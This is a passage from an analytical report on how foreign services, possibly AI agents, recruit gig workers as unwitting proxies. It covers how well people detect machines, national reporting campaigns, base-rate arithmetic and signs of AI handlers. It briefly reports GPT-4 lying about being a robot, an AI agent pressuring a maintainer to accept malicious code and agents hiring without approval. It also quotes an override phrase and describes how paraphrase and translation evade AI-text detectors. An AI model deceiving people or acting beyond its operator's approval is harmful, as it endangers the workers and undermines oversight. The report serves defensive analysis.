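An unwitting proxy, such as the driver at the naval base's gate, may have only the task itself as a clue. The German government concedes in a reply to parliament, *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (2026), that users can't see at first glance that an intelligence service is behind an account. It thinks an average user might still guess from the tasks or from how secretive the account is. That is reasonable when the task is arson. But Poland's ABW says the tasks in Russian recruitment adverts often seem unrelated to intelligence, and so does taking a single photograph of a gate.

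### Whether people can tell that they are talking to a machine

A worker might grow suspicious after realising that the client is software. The best evidence on how often people realise this comes from versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each judge chatted with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes. Some systems received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise an obvious machine. The table shows how often judges mistook the machine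 for the human in the 1,023 games.

| System | Judges were students | Judges were online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more than half the time, which is the rate expected from random guessing, so it seemed more human to them than the actual humans did. The online workers, who are the closest match to gig workers, were worse than the students at identifying every system as a machine. The prompts differed slightly between the two groups, which may explain part of the gap.

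Most judges relied on small talk, which didn't help much. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did either. A worker who wants to keep a client is even less likely to try these tactics.

A longer conversation may help people recognize an AI a little better. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that the researchers later ran 15-minute games with 205 new participants and GPT-5. Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human* reports that GPT-5 was judged human 59.3 percent of the time. That rate is lower than the earlier one, but the model had changed along with the time limit, so it's unclear how much the extra ten minutes contributed.

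*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also found that judges did poorly. It tested a language model in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to give it away. The judges' final answers were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

Judges in a Turing test know that one of their partners is a machine, but gig workers usually don't know when they are dealing with one. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the gig workers' situation, in which researchers put undisclosed AI agents into teams that worked together by text. The 786 participants then made 1,572 judgments about which teammates were human and did no better than chance. They relied on how fast, fluent or scripted a teammate seemed, which had little to do with whether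 the teammate was a machine.

People also suspect AI involvement when there is none. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61 percent of participants in discussions without any AI believed one was taking part.

People still have a better chance of recognizing a machine when it speaks. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 84 percent of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. But they misclassified about 30 percent of the dialogues between two people, and newer voice systems may be harder to detect.

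Outside experiments, few people ask whether they are talking to an AI. *Are you an AI?* (2026) found that clients texting with crisis counsellors suspected AI in 0.8 percent of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6 percent in March 2025. Counsellors offered reassurance in 84 percent of the 1,157 conversations where a client was suspicious. More than half of the reassured clients then became less suspicious, and another 28 percent moved on. An AI handler willing to lie can offer the same reassurance, as GPT-4 did when a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot.

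### Why suspecting a machine may not lead to a report

A worker who recognizes that a client is an AI may carry on with the job, as the 31 applicants for the robot-shell job on RentAHuman seemed willing to do. Working for software is legal, and someone who joined a marketplace for AI employers has no reason to report one to the police.

Demir, the student who warned an open-source project about sabotage, mistook an AI agent for a human hacker, but his warning was still useful because he had recognised that the code was dangerous.

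Public warnings should therefore describe suspicious tasks and leave investigators to work out who or what is behind them. If a platform asked its workers to report every client that might be an AI, it could expect many reports about ordinary people who type quickly. Many of the reports that correctly identified an AI would concern harmless jobs.

### Fear of punishment

Someone who has already done a job for a hostile service risks prison by reporting it. In April 2026, Germany raised the usual penalty for working as an agent of a foreign intelligence service to between six months and ten years in prison. Previously, the maximum was five years, and courts could impose a fine instead of a prison sentence.

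The threat of prison may deter someone who hasn't yet replied to an advert, but it gives someone who photographed a barracks last week a reason to delete the chat. Investigators have a lot to gain from hearing from that second person, because a report after the first task could prevent another. Shields, in *Russia's "Disposable" Agents*, cites research by Bart Schuurman of Leiden University, who found that nearly 40 percent of the recruits in his sample took part in more than one operation.

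The tasks also tend to become more serious. In *Over 30 terrorist attacks and 11 poisonings of military personnel*, Kravchenko (2026) describes a pattern Ukrainian police see, in which recruits start by taking a photograph or moving a package and go on to arson and murder. The handler may use the early tasks for blackmail. An offer of leniency would weaken that blackmail because the recruit would have less to fear if the police found out.

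Some laws already make such an offer. Germany's criminal code has long allowed courts to reduce or waive the punishment of an agent who voluntarily stops and tells the authorities what they know. Ukraine's treason law exempts a citizen from punishment only if they report the contact before doing anything to carry out the task, so it doesn't cover someone who has already delivered a first parcel. The German rule is better suited to gradual recruitment, but recruits have to know about it. The press release for Germany's public campaign mentions prison sentences of up to ten years but not leniency.

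A recruit could exploit leniency by taking the money, doing the damage and then confessing to escape punishment. A government can limit this risk by reserving the most generous treatment for people who come forward before anyone is hurt and hand over their messages and payment records. An unwitting worker has usually committed no serious offence and needs no leniency, but may not know that and may be just as afraid to call as a knowing recruit.

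Some recruits can't report safely from their own phones. In a case in Rivne, according to Kravchenko, a handler put a surveillance program on a girl's phone and watched what she did. Asking for help through a chatbot would be dangerous for her, so she would need a police officer she could visit or a number to call from someone else's phone.

### What colleagues and families notice

People close to a proxy may notice a change without learning anything about the handler. In *Russia is recruiting girls to kill soldiers* (2026), Ukraine's police chief, Ivan Vyhivskyi, asks parents to look out for unexplained income, money from strangers, sudden trips, rented rooms and suspicious tasks. These signs are useful for spotting a recruited 15-year-old, but an adult who does gig work already gets money from strangers and runs odd errands every week, so a spouse would see nothing new.

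Colleagues often keep quiet even when they notice something. In the early 2000s, researchers at the Pentagon's PERSEREC office interviewed officials at US federal agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and staff. Participants were willing to report behaviour obviously connected to spying, such as passing classified documents to a foreign officer. They were reluctant to report personal problems such as heavy drinking, because they didn't see how these related to security and didn't want to damage a colleague's career.

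Another reason some of Ames's colleagues didn't report him was that they thought his wife's family money explained his spending. An engineer who tells her office she does some consulting for a marine supplier gives an equally ordinary explanation, and she may believe it herself.

Employers could make reporting easier by asking about specific events, such as "Has anyone outside the company asked you or a colleague for a maintenance schedule?" Staff can answer this without accusing anyone, and the engineer could answer it truthfully before she had decided whether the supplier was real.

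### Campaigns in Germany, Poland and Ukraine

Germany launched its campaign, "Don't become a disposable agent!", on 2 September 2025. The federal police and three intelligence services wanted social media users to ignore recruiters and report them, according to the BKA (2025). Newsday quotes the police warning that recruits are "used" and then "thrown away".

*Sabotage stoppen*, a leaflet by the domestic intelligence service BfV, is aimed at people who have received an offer and those close to them. In it, the BfV also asks for tips about channels that broker such jobs and guarantees confidentiality. A reader who knows of a channel can report it without admitting to having taken part.

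The campaign's stated aim was to get people to turn recruiters down and report them. In May 2026, the German government told parliament that the campaign had achieved its aim because it had attracted public attention. The government gave no figures for refusals or reports, so its answer doesn't show whether the campaign worked.

Poland's ABW opened a reporting chatbot on Telegram in December 2025. It asks users whether someone has told them to photograph important places or do other prohibited things. A government spokesman said reports are anonymous. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that the technology site Spider's Web questioned whether the state should send people to an app so popular with criminals and extremists. But Russian recruiters use Telegram, so the people they approach already have the app they need to make a report.

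Poland also announced an app for the wider public after the sabotage of a railway line in November 2025. Alioth Foundation's *Operation Horizon app* (2025) says that the military's cyber force was developing it so that citizens could report sabotage, threats and suspicious activity. A passer-by who sees someone filming a railway bridge could use such an app, while the chatbot mainly serves people who have received an offer. In 2026 ABW added a television and internet campaign in Polish, English, Ukrainian and Russian that promotes the chatbot. ABW's announcement of the campaign, *Ruszyła kampania społeczna „Cichy Front”* (2026), includes no results.

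Ukraine has published the most figures. Its chatbot, "Burn the FSB-man", had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). The total had passed 18,000 by February 2026, an average of about 1,300 new reports a month. Police also say that 260 children have reported attempts to recruit them and that these reports helped prevent attacks.

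These figures show that people will report recruiters in large numbers, at least in a country at war. They don't show what share of recruits do so, because nobody knows how many people the recruiters contacted. Euromaidan Press credits the chatbot with helping to detain more than 600 people over 18 months, but the chatbot didn't exist for most of that time. The SSU says it and the police prevented 84 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026, but doesn't say how many of those cases began with a report. None of the three countries has published data on whether its campaign made people less likely to accept a job.

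### What a warning to gig workers could say

The Ukrainian campaign comes closest to what gig workers need. The SSU's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* (2026) warns that a recruiter may pose as an employer, a volunteer or a police officer. It also lists tasks people should report, such as delivering an unknown parcel, photographing a building or buying certain materials from a construction store.

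Those tasks are ordinary work on a gig platform. An estate agent needs photographs of buildings, and a builder may send someone to buy cement, so a platform's warning has to be narrower. It could read: "Has a client asked you to photograph a military site, a power station or a railway, or to deliver a parcel and keep it secret? Report the job here, even if you have already done it." Workers don't have to decide whether the client is foreign, criminal or an AI. With a report button on the job page, they also wouldn't have to work out which agency to call, and the client's account would be attached to the report automatically.

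The warning should tell workers to keep the evidence. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, quoted by LB.ua, advises people to end the conversation, refuse the task and save screenshots, contact details and payment details. These records could lead investigators to an AI handler's other accounts even if the handler abandoned the account it used to contact the worker.

Workers also need a reason to report suspicious jobs. RUSI's paper on Russian sabotage suggests rewarding people who report recruitment attempts or suspicious financial offers. It also recommends placing warnings at cryptocurrency cash desks, where recruits collect their money. A driver who reports the photography job and refuses it loses the $10 fee. The platform could pay the fee for any job a worker reports in good faith, which would cost less than a reward and give people less incentive to invent suspicions.

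### The cost of mistaken reports

Russia encourages people to report almost anything to its security service, the FSB. Charter 97's *Russians Handed Over 150 Thousand Denunciations Against Each Other To The FSB* (2026) gives the FSB's own figures on these reports for 2025.

| | Central hotline | Regional offices |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 68,785 | 77,772 |
| Reports the FSB called "operationally significant" | 455 | 15,233 |
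| Share called significant | 0.7% | 20% |

After the FSB checked the reports, authorities prosecuted 18 people for terrorism or sabotage, about one for every 8,100 reports. The regional offices may have received better tips because callers knew local people and places, or the offices may just have applied the label more freely.

These numbers come from a country where an airline has ordered staff to denounce colleagues with anti-war views, and where the interior ministry tells citizens to be suspicious of "overly focused" faces. A narrower request for reports should produce fewer useless ones. Germany's domestic intelligence service asks callers not to misuse its hotline to denounce fellow citizens (BfV, 2024).

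Mistaken reports waste investigators' time and can harm the people named in them. Many of the recruits arrested in Poland were Ukrainian, so a campaign there could easily prompt reports about Ukrainians who are only taking photographs or delivering parcels. A platform can reduce this harm by asking workers to report the job and the client's account, and by keeping other workers' names out of the first review. Its staff can then check the account's other jobs before passing anything to the police. If three drivers each report a request involving the same gate, the platform has a much stronger reason to call the base than any one driver had.

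## Weighing the signals: false alarms and missed cases

Three reports about the same gate are stronger evidence than one, but a platform needs to know how much stronger before it calls the base or gives anyone the drivers' names. That depends on how rare proxies are and how often innocent people produce the same signals.

### The chance that a flagged person is a proxy

Suppose ten of a gig platform's one million workers are proxies. The base rate, the share of people examined who are proxies, is then one in 100,000. An automated check flags 80 percent of the proxies (its detection rate) and 0.4 percent of everyone else (its false positive rate).

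The check flags eight proxies. It also flags 0.4 percent of the other 999,990 workers, or about 4,000 people. Only eight of the 4,008 alerts are right, which is about 0.2 percent. For any base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the chance that a flagged person is a proxy is:

bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

These numbers are invented, but a false positive rate of 0.4 percent would be quite good. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning systems for detecting computer intrusions have a false positive rate of around 1 percent, and only rare exceptions reach 0.1 percent. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a very low false positive rate because nearly all the activity it examines is harmless.

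A summary score doesn't show how many people a detector flags. In the tests for *OrgForge-IT*, two language models both had an F1 score of 0.80, but one flagged three people in the simulated company and the other flagged 41.

The best-known calculation of this kind for spies comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a US scientific advisory body. It uses a hypothetical example in which 10,000 employees of security agencies take a polygraph test, and ten of them are spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, about 1,600 innocent employees also fail, so 99.5 percent of those who fail are innocent. If they set it to accuse fewer people, it catches fewer spies, and 95 percent of those who fail are still innocent. The council thought real polygraphs were less accurate than the example assumes.

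It also found that the base rate matters far more than the quality of the test. If a weaker test catches half of the guilty, and half of the criminal suspects who take it are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail are guilty. If employees take the same test and one in a thousand is a spy, 0.4 percent of those who fail are spies.

Investigators can therefore improve their results by narrowing the group before they apply a test. Suppose other evidence has made one client account on the platform suspicious, and 300 workers, three of them proxies, have done jobs for it. The check whose alerts were right 0.2 percent of the time would now flag two or three proxies and about one innocent person, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be right. This is a practical reason, besides privacy, to start with the account that posts the errands.

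Nobody knows the true base rate, and the council says the same of every kind of screening. If the platform had 100 proxies instead of ten, 2 percent of the alerts would be for real proxies. Any probability an investigator gives that a flagged worker is a proxy therefore depends on a guess about how many proxies exist.

### Combining weak signals

Odds make it easier to add further signals. The odds that a randomly chosen worker is a proxy are about 1 to 100,000. An alert is 200 times as likely for a proxy as for an innocent worker (80 divided by 0.4), so it multiplies the odds by 200, raising them to about 1 to 500.

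A second, independent signal would have to multiply the odds that a flagged worker is a proxy by about 500 to make them even. A check that flagged 80 percent of proxies and 0.16 percent of innocent people would do this. Of the 4,008 workers already flagged, it would leave about six proxies and six innocent people.

Few signals are that good, but several weaker ones can achieve the same result in stages. The table continues the invented example.

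| Check | Flags this share of proxies | Flags this share of innocent people | Proxies left | Innocent people left | Chance that a person left is a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Automated check of all workers | 80% | 0.4% | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Comparison of their clients and job locations | 75% | 1% | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| Analyst's review of messages and payments | 67% | 5% | 4 | 2 | 67% |

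At 0.2 percent, little is justified beyond rechecking records the platform already holds. That check has to be automatic, because at two hours per person, 4,008 reviews would take more than four people a full year. At 13 percent, asking for someone's payment records is easier to defend, and at 67 percent so is an interview. These steps must also meet separate legal tests, and none of the percentages measures what the worker knew, since an unwitting driver who photographs the gate counts as a proxy here.

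The checks reduce false alarms from 4,000 to two, but they also screen out six of the ten proxies. Each check that protects innocent people also removes some real proxies from scrutiny.

The multiplication works only if the signals are independent. Among innocent people, and separately among proxies, setting off one signal must not make a person more likely to set off the other. Suppose the automated check flags workers who photograph guarded sites, and the second flags workers who often take jobs near a naval base. An innocent courier who lives beside the base may set off both. If half of the 4,000 innocent workers do so, 2,000 of them remain alongside about six proxies. Only 0.3 percent of the people left are then proxies, but an investigator who assumed independence would estimate 50 percent.

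Aldrich Ames's house, Jaguar and credit card bills together were little stronger evidence of spying than any one of them alone, because a rich wife would have explained all three. The match between his deposits and his meetings added more, because her money would not have explained it. Likewise, the three drivers' reports count separately if each driver found the request odd without talking to the others, but they are closer to a single report if all three drivers had just read the same warning in a chat group.

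Designers of insider-threat software have tried to deal with this. *elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes a system that combined alerts from 76 detectors into a single threat score for each employee, using a Bayesian network, which can represent how signals depend on one another.

Goldberg, Young and colleagues, in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), also combined many detectors, giving preference to those whose biases were uncorrelated. The combined ranking came within 5 percent of the best single detector, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. This is useful because a security team can't know in advance which detector will work best on the next insider.

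### The test of RentAHuman's screening rules

One published test comes close to the problem of finding an AI handler's errands. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules for job posts on RentAHuman and ran them on the 303 posts they had collected. Their result looks far better than the one in the invented example.

| Rule looks for | Posts flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Many places at low pay | 35 | 1 |
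| Payment or contact outside the platform | 18 | 0 |
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 0 |
| Requests to follow social media accounts | 5 | 0 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 0 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 0 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 1 |

The researchers had judged 51 posts abusive. The rules flagged all of them and one other post. Some posts set off several rules, so the rows add up to more than 52.

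This overstates how well the rules work because the researchers wrote them after labelling the posts and then tested them on the same posts. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that this order prevents circularity. It did keep the rules from influencing the labels, but it also let the researchers fit the rules to abuse they had already seen. A fairer test would apply the unchanged rules to the following month's posts.

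The labels were not entirely independent of the rules. One researcher had marked two posts as borderline, and both agreed to call them abusive after the rules had flagged them. If those posts had stayed in the harmless group, there would have been three false alarms. The count also leaves out obvious test and spam posts.

The sample is also small. One false alarm among 252 harmless posts is a rate of 0.4 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 2 percent.

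About 17 percent of the posts were abusive, which made each alert much more likely to be right. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that the share of correct alerts is misleading when threats are more common in a sample than in the real world. If a rule set with the same detection and false positive rates were used to find something as rare as one case in 100,000, only about one alert in 400 would be right.

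The rules are also designed to catch crude abuse rather than proxies. None of them concerns photographs or locations, so a post offering one person $10 to photograph a naval base's gate would apparently pass. Most of the posts they catch, such as offers to pay hundreds of people to follow an account, probably have nothing to do with espionage. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the low number of false alarms to how crude the abuse is, and they call the rules a minimum baseline. A platform could reasonably use the rules against mass account creation, but the test doesn't measure how well anyone could find an AI handler's recruits.

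### Twenty proxies and one discovery

An AI handler can use many proxies at once, which gives investigators more chances to find one. Suppose it has 20 proxies, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of discovery. The chance that investigators find none of them is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so the chance that they find at least one is about 33 percent. With 100 proxies, the chance of finding at least one would be about 87 percent.

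A single discovery may leave most of the operation intact. When investigators find anyone among the 20, they find 1.2 people on average, so nearly 19 remain. A gig worker may know only the name of a client account, and other workers may have dealt with different accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a possible scheme in which one worker creates accounts and another uses them, and neither needs to know the other exists.

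Investigators would therefore gain more from evidence that links proxies to each other than from getting slightly better at finding individuals. On average, they find 0.4 of the 20 proxies. Doubling each proxy's chance of discovery would raise that average to 0.8. If instead one discovery gave them a 50 percent chance of finding each of the others, for example through a shared wallet, the average would rise to about 3.5.

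The 33 percent figure also assumes that each proxy is detected independently of the others. Suppose instead that the only way to find the 20 proxies is through one wallet that pays them all, and investigators have a 2 percent chance of noticing it. The chance of finding anyone falls to 2 percent, but noticing the wallet exposes all 20, so the average number found is still 0.4. A service that finds no proxies for years could therefore be facing a small threat or a large one that it would discover all at once.

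### Testing a program with planted cases

The staff of a detection program know how many people they have caught but not how many they have missed. They can estimate their detection rate by planting test cases and counting how many they find.

Maloof and Stephens tested their detection system, elicit, on a real company's internal network. They recorded how employees searched for, opened and printed files, and testers then used their own accounts to act out five scenarios based on public espionage and insider cases. In one, an employee collected technical documents about aviation that had nothing to do with the job. Over two months, elicit flagged the testers on 16 of the 19 days when they acted as insiders. It flagged an average of 23 of the 1,548 users it scored each day, so when it caught a tester, it would also have flagged about 22 innocent colleagues.

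Sixteen out of 19 is 84 percent, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 97 percent. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because several of the days came from the same tester and scenario. The testers were also told to keep their acting separate from their normal work, which real insiders may not do.

The PRODIGAL researchers used more cases. Over 16 months, an independent team planted 54 examples of 28 scenarios among the records of 5,500 real computer users, and the developers learned the details only afterwards. This prevented them from fitting the detectors to the test, the mistake made with the RentAHuman rules. Goldberg and colleagues point out that they could measure how well the system found the planted cases but not its true false alarm rate, because nobody knew whether some of the 5,500 users were real insiders.

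A false positive rate that looks low in a test may be too high in practice. A rate of 1 percent is common in published work, but *Facade* (2024), a study of insider-threat detection in a large organisation, calls it unacceptable in its own setting.

Researchers have tried to predict accuracy without a full trial. From 2016 to 2019, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a program that developed mathematical models to forecast how well current and proposed insider-threat systems would perform. IARPA (2021) reports that a commercial company and an organisation acting for the US government used the program's tools.

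A gig platform could test itself by planting fake hostile job posts without telling its reviewers. Suppose the reviewers found 80 percent of the planted posts and 12 real hostile ones. The platform could estimate that there were 15 real hostile posts and that it had missed three. This estimate assumes that planted posts are as easy to find as real ones. If reviewers catch only 20 percent of real hostile posts, there were 60 and they missed 48. This assumption is the main weakness of planted cases, because their writers can imitate only methods they have thought of.

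### Estimates from overlap and delay

If two sources find proxies independently, the overlap between their lists can show roughly how many both have missed. Suppose a platform's own checks find 40 proxies in a year, tips from the public find 30, and 12 people appear on both lists. The platform found 12 of the 30 people the public reported, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all proxies, there were 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different people, so both sources missed the other 42. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

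The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails in security work, because a platform that receives a tip will check the person named. If this raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimate would fall from 100 proxies to 60, and the program would look much better than it was. The method also needs correct identifications on both lists and a group that stays fairly stable during the year. The estimate leaves out proxies whom neither source could ever notice, such as workers whose single errand looked ordinary.

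Delay before discovery provides a different kind of estimate, the number of proxies who are active but not yet discovered. If proxies start at a steady rate, this equals the number who start each year multiplied by the average years before discovery. A service that eventually discovers 40 of each year's new proxies, on average nine months after their first task, has about 30 of them still undiscovered at any time.

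*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) applied this reasoning to 35 plots against Americans that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. Kaplan estimated start dates for 30 of them from court records and other public sources. The average plot lasted 270 days before an arrest or an attack. Thirty plots in 9.8 years is about three a year, and 270 days is 0.74 of a year, so about 2.3 of these plots were active at any time. Including the five plots without start dates raises this to 2.6.

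The longest cases are the most likely to be missing from such data. A plot that began in 2010 and lasted three years would not have ended in time for the study, so a simple average would understate how long plots last. Kaplan corrected for this statistically. Because ICCT identified some sabotage cases late, its counts for recent months are probably missing cases too.

Kaplan's estimate covers only plots that end in an arrest or an attack, not those that fizzle out. This limitation is modest for terrorism, because a bombing is hard to miss, but serious for small errands. If nobody learns that a hidden principal wanted a photograph, the driver who took it has no discovery date and is left out of the average. The delay method therefore gives only a minimum estimate for an AI handler's recruits.

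### How false alarms cause missed cases

Investigators who are following a false lead can't look for a real one. In the Ames inquiry, the only assigned investigator spent a year looking into a colleague's inheritance. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models this problem mathematically, with undercover teams either searching for plots or busy with one they have found.

In one of his examples, 100 new plots begin each year and each would take a year to carry out, so without any teams about 100 would be under way at once. With 30 teams, an average of 15 are busy and 15 are searching. The teams stop 60 percent of the plots, and about 40 remain undetected at any time. Because the number of busy teams tends to rise and fall with the number of plots, an agency could use its workload to estimate how many plots it hasn't found. The estimate depends on several assumptions, including a steady supply of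 plots and a detection rate that grows in proportion to the number of teams searching.

Kaplan then added false leads to the model and illustrated it with suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007. Bombers succeeded about 19 times a year, and the authorities stopped about 66 attempts. Kaplan assumed that Israel had 50 teams, because the real number is secret, and that only one lead in ten was real. In the model, about 41 teams are busy at any time, 37 of them with false leads. The false leads have the same effect as cutting each team's ability to detect plots by about four-fifths.

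Adding staff has a limited effect. IIASA (2014), an international research institute, reports Kaplan's estimate that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the share of plots detected from 80 to 89 percent. Collecting more information can even do harm. In a related model, Feinstein and Kaplan show that unexamined material piles up when an agency collects more than its analysts can handle.

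Clearing false leads faster may be a better use of effort. If the teams in the Israeli illustration spent half as long on each false lead and nothing else changed, Kaplan's equations imply that successful bombings would fall from 19 a year to about 12 or 13. An investigator facing 4,000 flagged workers could do the same by starting with the quickest checks that could clear a worker, such as whether the client who wanted photographs of the gate is the company that repairs it.

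## Establishing whether the handler is an AI

Suppose the company that repairs the gate knows nothing about the photographs. Investigators then have good reason to suspect that the driver is a proxy. They have his messages, the client's account details and the payment records, but they still have to work out whether the client was a person or an AI.

### Four possible findings

Investigators may find that a person chose the driver and wrote every message, or that a person made the decisions but used a language model to write or translate the messages. They may also find that a person set a goal and left an AI agent to find and instruct a driver, or that an agent hired the driver without its operator's approval. The client is an AI handler only in the last two cases.

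People have already directed AI agents in hostile operations, but no known case involved recruitment. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, used the company's Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations, and the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The closest public example of an agent acting without approval comes from AISI's hacking exercise, in which an agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

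| Finding | Who chose the driver | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Human handler | The handler | The handler's identity, movements and other contacts |
| Human using AI to write | The handler | The same, plus the handler's chatbot account |
| Human directing an AI agent | The agent, pursuing the human's goal | The human's instructions and everyone else the agent contacted |
| AI agent acting without approval | The agent | The agent's records, with the operator as a likely witness |

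Investigators can follow a human handler and wait for a mistake, but waiting is riskier with an AI agent, which could hire many more people in the meantime. If a person is directing the agent, arresting that person may not stop it, so investigators also need to copy its records and shut it down. If the agent acted without its operator's approval, the operator may be glad to hand over the records, and weeks of secret surveillance would be wasted.

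### Signs of automation in the job posts

The quickest evidence to check is when the client posted jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar measured the gaps between consecutive posts in their RentAHuman sample. The median gap was 4 minutes on the programmatic channels and about 34 minutes on the ordinary web pages. On the programmatic channels, 42 percent of the gaps were shorter than a minute, compared with 17 percent on the web.

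These figures combine all the accounts on a channel, so a short gap can mean two strangers happened to post at nearly the same time. Programmatic posting was also especially heavy in the platform's first three days, which would shorten the gaps even if nobody had posted unusually fast.

The gaps between a single account's posts are better evidence. The busiest account using the Model Context Protocol published 20 posts under three display names, one of them "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds. The next four busiest programmatic accounts had median gaps of 43 to 112 seconds. A person could paste in prepared adverts every 28 seconds for a while, but could hardly write them that fast.

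Repeated wording is another sign. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of posts with nearly identical titles, including several from individual programmatic accounts. But many honest employers reuse their adverts, so a template is weak evidence without the timing.

Some posts also gave an address where software collects the results, and a few of these addresses worked only on the client's own machine. A worker who tried one would have reached their own computer, so probably nobody tested the instructions before posting them.

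The "human" label on 300 of the 303 posts does not show whether a human or an AI wrote them, because programmatic posts get that label by default, according to Mehta and Deshkumar.

All these signs can show that software posted a job, but they don't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script.

### What regular timing can show

The timing of posts may also reveal whether a person is prompting an AI agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents ran on software that activates them at fixed intervals, typically of four hours or more. An agent should therefore post fairly regularly unless its owner keeps prompting it.

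Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the time gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A result of 0 means all the gaps are equal. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of an agent running by itself. Another 54.8 percent scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence, and 29.9 percent fell in between.

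On RentAHuman, 16 of the 19 gaps between the busiest account's posts were under two minutes. If those 16 were 28 seconds each and the other three were an hour each, the account would score above 2 on the same measure. Li's method would then classify it as human-influenced, even though its speed suggests software. The account could be both human-influenced and automated, because a person may start a program that then posts a batch of jobs. By contrast, a simple script on a timer would look like an independent AI agent.

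Li's main check on the method is also weaker than it appears, because Li gives conflicting reports of which accounts returned first after a shutdown. Moltbook closed for about 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing came back first, as expected if people were running them. But Li elsewhere explains a surge of accounts with regular timing after the restart by claiming that they needed no manual login and returned before the people did. The percentages are therefore best treated as rough.

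Timing was still more useful than wording for linking accounts. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about a third of all comments, and when several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This suggests that one script ran all four. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated phrases could easily have missed the connection.

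### Detecting machine-written messages

If the timing suggests automation, investigators can run the client's messages through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words and two sets of 297 AI passages. AI models wrote one set from simple prompts and the other by imitating a particular author after reading five samples of the author's work.

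*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors, including the same three products, on texts of various lengths. Its results for passages under 50 words are more relevant to gig work, where a client may write only a sentence or two.

| Test | Detector | AI text missed | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 words, simple prompt | Three commercial detectors | 0–1% | 0–4% |
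| About 500 words, imitating an author | Three commercial detectors | 10–18% | 0–4% |
| Under 50 words | Pangram | 0–22% | 0–3% |
| Under 50 words | GPTZero | 0–44% | 0–3% |
| Under 50 words | RoBERTa, an open-source detector | 0–44% | 29–49% |

The ranges for short passages cover different kinds of text and different AI models. The highest miss rates for Pangram and GPTZero come from news passages, and there seem to have been only nine of those per model. Without the news passages, Pangram missed at most 7 percent and GPTZero at most 20 percent. The third commercial detector, Originality.ai, returned no score for some short texts.

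Editing AI text makes it harder to detect. When Jabarian and Imas put the AI passages through a program designed to make them sound human, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught most of them. *NormDetect* (2026) reports that its detector, meant to produce few false alarms, caught 56.8 percent of paraphrased machine text in one test, compared with 45.9 percent for an earlier method.

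Translation is a particular problem because a foreign handler who doesn't write the driver's language well may rely on it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a study of Russian texts in which a detector was 99 percent accurate on freely generated text but only 62 percent accurate on machine translations. Kirichenko's own trained detector wrongly flagged a median of 3.4 percent of translated human prose and 6.6 percent of formal academic writing. In the worst of its 18 tests, those figures rose to 12 and 52 percent.

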